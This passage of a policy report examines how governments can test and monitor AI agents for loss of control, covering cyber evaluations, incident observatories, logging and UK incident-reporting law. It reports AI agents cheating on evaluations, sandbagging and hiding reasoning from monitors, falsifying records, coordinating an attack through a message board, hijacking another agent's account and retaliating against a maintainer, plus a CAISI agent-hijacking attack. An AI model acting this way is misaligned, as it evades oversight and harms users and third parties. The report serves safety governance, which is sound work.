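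OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results can be true, because ordinary coding tasks rarely give a model a reason to attack anyone, while AISI's simulation offered both a reason and an opportunity. Skill matters too, since a weaker model may begin an attack and fail to finish it. But AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Neither figure is an estimate for customers' agents, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, and OpenAI's tasks came from its own staff. AISI's result is the more useful warning for a government, because a society-wide failure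 is more likely to start in an unusual situation than during routine work.

AISI concluded that past incidents are a good guide to what to test for, but that detecting failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem. In the spring of 2026, an institute testing only for known failures would probably not have looked for hundreds of agents leaving each other messages in a package service.

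### Task lengths as advance notice

By running comparable tests on successive models, a government can see how fast models are improving, and so how long it has to prepare. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would take.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of cyberattack task at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. Length means how long the task takes an expert. For AISI's narrow tasks, the paper uses measured times for over a third and experts' guesses for the rest. It estimates a length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

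If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches some worrying length is:

notice = doubling time × log₂(worrying length ÷ current length)

Suppose a government wants to be ready before models can reliably complete cyber tasks of eight hours. Starting from 16 minutes, the length of task that models can reliably complete has to grow 30-fold, which takes about 4.9 doublings. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would have given the government more than three years to prepare. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, which would have given it less than two years.

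Both estimates were far too slow. In May 2026, less than eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of its tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because six tasks are a small sample and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model at the time. AISI also warns that its trend line is not a forecast. Still, an official who had used it as one would have planned for the wrong year. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and that models still exceeded them.

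Governments also get less warning when models become too capable for the tests. AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, testers can't tell from the results whether its true time horizon is 20 hours or 200. METR has a similar problem with its broader set of software tasks. It said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At that point, testers can still tell that a model is very capable, but not whether progress is speeding up or when models will reach the next threshold.

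AISI postpones the problem by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects the newest models would do even better with more.

The lasting solution is to write harder tests, but this takes time. Zero Energy took five months to build, about one doubling time by AISI's February estimate, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. An institute will probably always be late if it starts building a harder test only after models have beaten the old one.

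Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives governments some extra notice. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also expects this in 2027.

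### Models that recognise tests

A model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company or a network with no other users. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make test results a poor guide to how the model behaves in real work. A model that behaves well only when observed will look safer than it is, while one that treats a simulation as a harmless game may attack more readily than it would in a real network. AISI named evaluation awareness as the main limitation of its finding on GPT-6 Astra, but considered it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

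Making tests more realistic helps, but hiding them completely from the model is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when told to. It was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which testers often read for signs of deception. These findings come largely from experiments in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it sandbags on its own initiative. They still weaken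 any argument that a model is safe because it did badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file has not shown that it can carry out the attack. Testers therefore have to read what the model did as well as count its successes, which is slow when a single run can last 15 hours.

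### One agent in a test, thousands in use

AISI's ranges typically test one agent against one network. Once deployed, many agents share models, tools and messages. The most serious incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, depended on this sharing. About 700 agents joined the attack after finding each other through a message board. A test of the same model alone could have measured its hacking skill but not its tendency to recruit help.

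Repeated test runs can show how often an agent fails, but not whether many agents will fail at the same time. Agents that fail independently could have the same failure rate in tests as agents that all fail together on rare days.

Testing can also miss rare behaviour. If testers see no dangerous action in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 runs in a million. Models from a few months earlier may help testers estimate the rate more precisely, since deployers have already run them many more times than an institute could.

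An institute could instead release hundreds of agents into one simulated network and see what they do together. At the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, one trial with 700 agents would cost about $118,000, and testers would need many trials to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. A government could afford such a series of trials, but repeating it for every new model would be too expensive. A sensible compromise would be to test small groups routinely and large ones only when a model is much more capable than the last.

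### Access and the dispute between London and Washington

Developers give AISI their models voluntarily, and the most capable models come from American companies. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also not given AISI the then-latest version of Mythos and had not explained why.

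The US government wanted to ensure that American models were secure before it shared them with partners. The concern is reasonable, because a powerful model without its safeguards is worth stealing, and agents in AISI's own tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. But a security check of AISI's computers would have addressed the concern more directly than a review of each model. The delay was also bad for the US, since a second tester may find problems that the first one missed.

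Britain regained access to the latest models within about three weeks. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing them again. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with developers and the US government. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that the models included Google's Gemini. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggests that the agreement worked in practice. Narayan was still cautious about how long it would last, telling Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

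The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of AISI, also tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released version. CAISI's experts found two weaknesses that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When they combined these with a method for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Early access had taught the team how the system worked, which helped them attack it after release.

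In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that trailed the leading closed American models on cyberattacks. CAISI's role in the September dispute is less clear, because press reports referred only to review by "US authorities".

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, helps to enforce a law, so it does not depend only on companies' goodwill. Its testing of agents is at an earlier stage, and it has invited outside bids for the work.

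Even a cooperative developer decides which version testers get and for how long. AISI's results for Mythos Preview improved between two versions of the same model, so a test of an early version may understate what the released version can do. Longer tasks also require longer access. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on the same range took 42.6 hours, so testers who found something odd in the first set of runs would barely have had time for a second set.

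## Measuring what agents do once they are in use

A testing institute may have a model for a few days, while customers use it for months with tools and permissions that the testers did not choose. Nobody has a full record of that use, so governments have to work from partial evidence, including the tools developers publish for agents, the complaints users post online and the records companies keep private.

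### A survey of 177,000 agent tools

An agent can only do what its tools allow, so the available tools give a rough idea of what agents might be doing. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that connects an agent to an outside system, such as a calendar. It gives the agent a list of tools and their descriptions, and carries out the agent's tool calls. Because the format is standard, the same calendar server can work with agents from different developers.

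Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Removing duplicates, unpopular entries and pages that only described servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts who labelled samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time.

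| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported work where mistakes have moderate consequences, such as computer administration, but finance had unusually many action tools for a field where mistakes have serious consequences. General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads.

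Public tools can reveal a trend months before companies announce it. Someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its product in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. A government could therefore find signs on GitHub that agents are about to start moving money before those signs appear in a survey of banks. AISI has been developing this kind of monitoring with the Bank of England.

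The trend towards action is less certain than it appears in the table. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and a download shows that somebody installed a server, not that an agent used it. To calculate the shares, Stein assumed that each installation used every tool on the server once. Each installation of a browser server with 20 action tools would therefore count as 20 uses, even if the agent only clicked on links. On npm, one of the two download services in the study, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads. Much of the rise from 27% to 65% may therefore come from the popularity of a few browser tools.

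The survey doesn't cover private tools, so it could not have detected the agents in OpenAI's training runs. It also shows little about what people do with general-purpose tools, since the same browser tool can file a tax return or download malware. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents begin to write their own tools as needed. For now, it is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for establishing what agents have done.

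### The Loss of Control Observatory

Users sometimes post evidence of what an agent did wrong. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with funding from AISI, searches for these posts on X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how it found 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026:

1. **Collection.** Software searched for posts that mentioned AI together with either a word linked to misbehaviour or an expression of alarm. The posts also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
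2. **Screening.** A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the posts and their images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. When in doubt, it was supposed to assume an ordinary error. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. **Merging.** The researchers combined posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. A single story about an agent that deleted a user's emails accounted for 112 posts.

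No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In another incident, an operator revoked an agent's access to Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting there. These incidents show that agents can behave this way in ordinary use, outside tests.

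Most of the incidents did little harm, or harm that people could easily undo. In one exception, an agent managing a cryptocurrency project's funds sent a stranger tokens worth about $270,000, far more than the stranger had asked for.

The researchers were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intend. They often couldn't tell whether an agent had schemed or had simply misunderstood its instructions. The difference matters less to a government worried about ungoverned behaviour, because nobody authorised the agent to delete a database in either case. But not all of the 698 incidents involve an agent acting outside its limits. Some involve chatbots that lied, such as Grok, which spent months telling a user about a review process that did not exist.

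### Why the Observatory's figures do not give a rate

Calculating how often AI systems misbehave per use would require a count of all misbehaviour and a count of all uses. The 698 incidents and 183,420 posts provide neither, so dividing one by the other, which gives 0.38%, does not produce that rate.

The 183,420 posts are those that a first filter flagged as possibly relevant. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call them transcripts in their summary, but many may contain no transcript. The posts are not a sample of AI use. Uses in which nothing went wrong are almost entirely missing, because few people post about an agent that worked correctly, and many incidents are missing because nobody noticed or reported them.

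The ratio also depends on how the researchers set their filters, even if the agents' behaviour stays the same. If the first filter had removed half of the remaining posts without losing a real incident, the ratio would have doubled. Because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, requiring a score of 6 would have left only 182 incidents and lowered the ratio to 0.1%. The choice of score also matters because the researchers had checked the model's scores against human judgement on only 52 posts.

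Calculating a real incident rate would require the total number of agent runs, including those without incidents. Seven hundred incidents would be one in 10,000 if there were seven million runs, but one in a million if there were 700 million. Developers may know the number of runs on their own systems, but the Observatory does not.

### What could explain the rise

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, 4.9 times as many. A formula helps to separate the possible reasons:

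incidents counted = agent runs × share that go wrong × share of those that somebody posts × share of those posts that the method catches

If the number of runs tripled and people became 1.6 times as likely to post about a failure, the count would rise almost fivefold with no change in how agents behave.

*More posting* explains some of the rise. Posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general increased 1.3-fold, but both grew much more slowly than the incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. Incidents grew by about 47% a month before they adjusted for the volume of posts. The trend was still clear after the adjustment, but their estimate works out at roughly 27% a month. The adjustment cannot account for users who had learnt what to look for and may have shared clearer screenshots, which would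 raise the scores.

*News coverage* is harder to rule out. Merging posts about the same case stops a famous one from being counted many times, but a famous case can also encourage other people to report their own. The matplotlib story, for example, broke in the final month. Adjusting for the volume of posts would correct for some of this effect if coverage led to more posts of every kind, but not if it mainly encouraged people with good evidence to report.

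*More use* could explain the whole rise. Downloads in Stein's data grew by an average of about 49% a month between January 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, they would have increased almost fivefold between the Observatory's first and last months, about as much as the incidents did. The match may be a coincidence, since downloads are a poor measure of how often agents are run and probably did not grow evenly. But several new agents came out during those months, including the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, which also suggests that use grew quickly.

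The figures therefore do not show that a typical agent became more likely to misbehave. This is only partly reassuring, because if people run five times as many agents at the same failure rate, society has five times as many failures to deal with.

### The peak in July 2026

The Observatory's later figures attracted more attention. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) that the Observatory had recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and that its total for 2026 had reached 1,664. In *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026), The News International called the July figure a record.

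July was not clearly a record. There were 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July. The Observatory may have changed its method in between, which would make the two figures incomparable. June also seems to have been a quiet month. If the total of 1,664 runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 incidents a month, so some of the increase in July was a return to the earlier level.

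News coverage is a more plausible explanation for July than for the earlier rise, because the attack on Hugging Face became public that month. Many people who use agents at work must have read about it, and some may have looked more closely at their own agents' behaviour. Comparing daily counts in July with the volume of posts would help to test this.

The news site Arab48 (2026) reports that the share of more serious cases was also rising, although most still did little damage. In August, an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user. The agent later apologised but could not put the person back on the list. An agent that removes other people's bookings to help its user could do the same with hospital appointments.

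Most of the people who posted the 2026 cases were software developers, according to Eastern Eye. Nurses or bank clerks who see an agent behave strangely may not realise it is important, and confidentiality rules may stop them from posting a screenshot. The Observatory is therefore likely to detect problems in coding long before problems in health care or payments. It would also miss most incidents inside an AI developer's laboratory, where the July attack began.

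Databases built from news reports miss even more of these small cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents in May, June and July combined. An automated monitor filed the Observatory's entire July count as a single incident (OECD, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*).

### Records that only companies hold

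The companies that build agents, run them or sell them services hold the best evidence about agents in use. Some developers already publish reports on how people use their products, usually as totals for different kinds of work. The mix of work varies widely by data source. In Stein's comparison, computer and mathematical work made up 36% of use on Anthropic's Claude website, 52% of use through its interface for developers, 30% of queries to Perplexity's web-browsing agent, Comet, and 92% of tool downloads.

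These reports describe what people want from agents but include little about what went wrong. An activity log is more useful for investigating failures because it records what an agent did step by step. A good log includes the time of each tool call, the permission used, the result and the name of anyone who approved the call. The agent should not be able to edit the log. Developers and deployers commonly keep such logs, but they don't always read them, as the Medicare breach showed.

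A developer could use its logs to calculate how often its agents take unauthorised actions, which posts on X cannot show. Each month, it could check a random sample of agent runs and publish how many it checked and how many contained unauthorised actions. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, the developer would have to check about a million to find ten cases, so software would need to do most of the reading. People could then check a smaller sample to see how often the software was wrong.

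A cloud provider can see how much computing power an account uses, but may not know what the agents on its machines are doing. A payment network can see who paid whom and when, but not the instruction that led to the payment. Stein suggests that financial monitoring should track agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated they are in particular markets or hours, and how closely their actions move together. The last measure would be especially useful for spotting correlated failures.

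None of this is possible unless the payment network can tell an agent from a person. Researchers have therefore proposed agent identifiers, which are signed codes that an agent would present when it contacted a website or made a payment. The website could check the code with its issuer and keep a record of it. If the agent caused trouble, the website would know whom to contact. If several companies recorded the same code, an authorised investigator could follow the agent from one service to the next.

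Identifiers are most useful for tracing agents that follow the rules but make mistakes, and much less useful for tracing agents that are trying to avoid detection. They might have saved time after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company did not know whose agents had broken in. But those agents used stolen credentials, and an agent that steals a password may also omit its identifier. Websites could be suspicious of visitors without identifiers, but that would include human visitors, who don't have them either.

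| Source | Does it exist? | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|
| Public tool directories | Yes | Anyone |
| Posts on X | Yes | Anyone, though large searches need special access |
| Developers' usage reports | Yes, from some companies | The public sees totals, the company sees the details |
| Activity logs | Yes, with varying quality | The developer or deployer, and investigators it admits |
| Monitoring of agent payments | Trials with public tool data; transaction tracking is a proposal | Payment companies and financial authorities |
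| Identifiers that outsiders can check | Mainly a proposal | The issuer and the services an agent contacts |

The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists monitoring of both individual AI systems and the wider AI ecosystem among its research topics. Including the ecosystem fits the evidence, because no single company could see a failure that involves one firm's model, another's tools and a third's payment service. But the Consensus does not give governments access to anyone's records or settle which body should hold them.

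### Privacy, secrecy and state power

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain what they cannot detect. The Medicare breach supports this, since it was discovered only through OpenAI's records. But records that show what agents do would also reveal information about the people who use them.

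An agent's log may include its user's emails, medical questions and bank balance. Public data can also raise privacy problems. The Observatory uses posts that people chose to share, and it removes usernames before researchers read them. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues print the ID numbers of individual posts so that readers can check them, and readers can also use these numbers to find out who wrote a post. People who complain about their software on X may not expect a government-funded study to use their posts.

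Much useful monitoring does not need private content. A financial authority can count the payments agents make each hour without knowing what anybody bought. Companies could keep the detailed logs and release the relevant part only to investigate a specific incident. They could also delete logs after a fixed time, but OpenAI's review of its past records would have found far less if the company had deleted everything after 30 days.

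Companies may want to keep logs private because the logs can reveal who their customers are, how a product works and which weaknesses they have yet to fix. Unfixed weaknesses are a good reason to delay publication, because disclosing them helps attackers. A regulator could receive such details in confidence and publish them later. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold basic totals, such as the number of agent runs or how many of those runs a company checked.

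The most serious objection to monitoring agents is that it could enable state surveillance. A government that could connect every agent's actions to its user would know what people read, buy and ask for help with. It could use a system built to detect faulty agents to identify its critics, and a promise from today's ministers not to do this would not bind their successors.

Identifiers that name the deployer but not the user can reduce this danger. An agency that wants to stop a faulty agent usually needs to reach the deployer first, because the deployer can revoke the agent's credentials. If investigators later need the user's name, they can ask a court to order the deployer to provide it. An independent body could also hold the list of identifiers, so that police and ministers could not search it freely. This arrangement offers most of the safety benefit with much less surveillance. It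 fails when someone runs an agent at home, because the deployer is then also the user. A sensible rule might therefore require identifiers only for companies that run large numbers of agents, or for agents with access to sensitive systems.

### Agents on openly available models

An agent that runs on an open-weight model may leave no usage report or log, and the person running it can ignore a rule about identifiers. Critics can reasonably say that monitoring would burden cooperative companies and miss the agents that governments most need to find. Strict rules for closed models might also push some users towards open ones.

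An agent that rents a server, sends money or visits a website may still leave a record with another organisation, whichever model it runs on. Public tool directories cover both open and closed models. A hospital can also log every request to its own systems and limit what any unknown visitor can do, without knowing whether the visitor is a person or an agent.

This reply is strong for agents that need a lot of computing power or use regulated services, but weak for a small agent that runs on a home computer and browses the web like a person. Monitoring of services can reveal some of what such an agent does, but not who is responsible for it or how many others like it are running. This gap will matter more as open-weight models catch up with today's strongest agents.

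## Reporting of incidents and near misses

Developers and deployers hold most of the evidence about how their agents behave, so governments often depend on them to report incidents. The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring such reports for AI, but these mostly apply after serious harm. Aviation also collects reports of near misses, and its experience suggests that they are at least as useful for early warning as reports of actual harm.

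### How a near-miss report works in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

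The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Suppose a pilot today descends too early because of an ambiguous chart, notices the mistake and climbs again. The report then goes through these steps:

1. The pilot describes what happened and why on a short form. There doesn't have to be any damage, and controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports too.
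2. The pilot sends the form to NASA, within 10 days if he or she wants protection from penalties.
3. Experienced aviation analysts read it. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can remove it, such as the publisher of the chart.
4. NASA sends back the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details from the report.
5. NASA adds reports to a public database and describes some of them in a newsletter, so that pilots at other airlines can learn from them.

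In return, the FAA normally doesn't fine the pilot or suspend their licence for the mistake. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The reports go to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could ground them.

People choose whether to file reports, so the number of reports doesn't show how dangerous flying is. The system is useful for finding new kinds of failure and telling others about them. OpenAI had no similar system in the summer of 2026. If the staff who saw the agents' message board and those who handled the later outage had sent short reports to the same person, that person might have connected the two events before the attack on Hugging Face.

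### What the AI laws require

A government must know about an event before it can respond. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, distinguishes reporting from response and points out that no US federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The EU has one reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

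| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| **Applies from** | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Who reports** | Provider | Provider | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
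| **Trigger** | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Broadly the same as California |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Recipient** | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
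| **Confidentiality** | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other sensitive information | Same | Exempt from public records requests | Appears to follow California |
| **Maximum penalty** | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems. The EU's rule for general-purpose models sets no fixed deadline for reporting incidents, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives signatories 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

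The triggers matter more than the deadlines. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's list is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries that result from a loss of control or from somebody stealing or altering a model's weights. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke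 such behaviour.

It is unclear whether this law would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The attack injured nobody, so deception was the only possible ground for requiring a report. Some agents falsified records, and the evaluation was meant to test their hacking skills, not their honesty. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to understand a scorer, and that this had little to do with a catastrophe. A law will give a government little early warning if developers can dispute whether they must report such a serious event.

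A deadline also has no effect until the company knows about the incident. OpenAI took about 83 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. A 24-hour deadline running from OpenAI's internal record of the breach would have cut that to about 55 days, and a 15-day deadline to about 69. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time before that record. In any case, none of the four rules clearly covers a breach that did so little damage.

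### The UK's plan of October 2026

On 12 October, the British government promised to look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how others could learn from them quickly. It said it would consider doing this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it. The Cabinet Office specifically mentioned loss of control, and warned that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

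The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament, would tighten the reporting rules for essential services such as hospitals and power companies. They currently have to report an incident within 72 hours if it has actually had an adverse effect. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament* explains that the bill would add incidents "capable of having" such an effect. This would include some events that AI safety researchers would call near misses.

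Organisations would have to send their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). The first notice would only need to identify the organisation, the affected service and the incident. This division is sensible because a company can describe what it has seen long before it knows the cause. Fines for serious breaches of the rules would depend on the company's turnover.

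In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI and society, objected that the October plan contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

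The government promised to work out the details with the operators who would have to carry out the measures, which supports her reading. Requiring victims to report incidents is still worthwhile, because a victim may notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did. But Services Australia didn't know about its breach, so it could not have reported it.

### Later changes to the bill

On 19 October, a week after the announcement, the government went further and tabled an amendment that would help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It planned to consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an existing act.

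The new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. Critics disagree about how far it reaches. Jack Miller, chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, argues in *Cyber security* that it doesn't go far enough, because a company can't lose oversight it never had. He also reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

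Miller's company, HelmGuard, sells security products, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but he supports his case with a near miss there. HelmGuard found its agents skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Miller writes that the bill would not require a company to report such a near miss. The government could solve the problem of missing oversight by requiring companies to report unauthorised actions even when nobody was watching the agent.

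Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If a power company used an AI model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier. She also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

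Her point about scrutiny is fair, since MPs should know what a power covers before they grant it. Her warning that regulation could delay Britain's access to new models is less convincing as an argument against incident reporting. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The bill wasn't yet law, so its requirements can't have caused those delays, and a duty to report incidents doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

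If Smith is right about critical suppliers, Polo's objection is weaker than it was in October, because a regulator could bring some developers under the bill by designating them. But the regulator would have to choose to do so, and a power to demand information after an incident does not oblige developers to report one unprompted. AI developers in Britain therefore still seem to have no general duty to report what their agents do.

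The bill had not passed by the end of November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December.

### Who would read the reports

In Britain, a report about an agent might reach the right organisation but be read by no one who recognises its importance. *Summary of the Bill*, a government page, lists twelve regulators that enforce the existing rules in different sectors. If the same agent entered the computer systems of a hospital, a water company and an airport, three regulators might each receive one unremarkable report. The NCSC would get copies of all three, so its staff would have the best chance of noticing the connection.

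AI's role in incidents would be easier to find if the reporting form asked about it. In February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed adding such a question. His amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would have made organisations state whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in an autonomous or adaptive system, even if somebody had reduced or prevented the failure's effects. The minister wanted to keep the law neutral between technologies, and Spencer withdrew the proposal.

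The minister's general principle was reasonable, since laws that name a technology can soon become outdated. But a question on a form is easy to change and would take little effort to answer. It also became more necessary during the year. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Most of those probably involved criminals using AI, which makes it harder to find the few in which an agent acted without anyone's instructions.

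Lessons from reported incidents also have to be shared. After filing a full report, data centres and certain digital and IT service providers would have to notify any customers the incident had probably harmed. Customers may mistake such a message for fraud, especially if it asks them to change their passwords. A survey of 1,000 British adults by Exclaimer, which sells email software, found that 46% had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. The survey wasn't about incident warnings, but it supports the advice to agree on a trusted channel in advance.

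Sharing across borders could be harder. Telecompaper reports that the government wanted to limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would protect sensitive details about weaknesses in essential services. But the same agents might be running in Japan or India, so British officials would need another way to warn those countries, such as a public notice without the sensitive parts.

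### An agent in a hospital supplier's system

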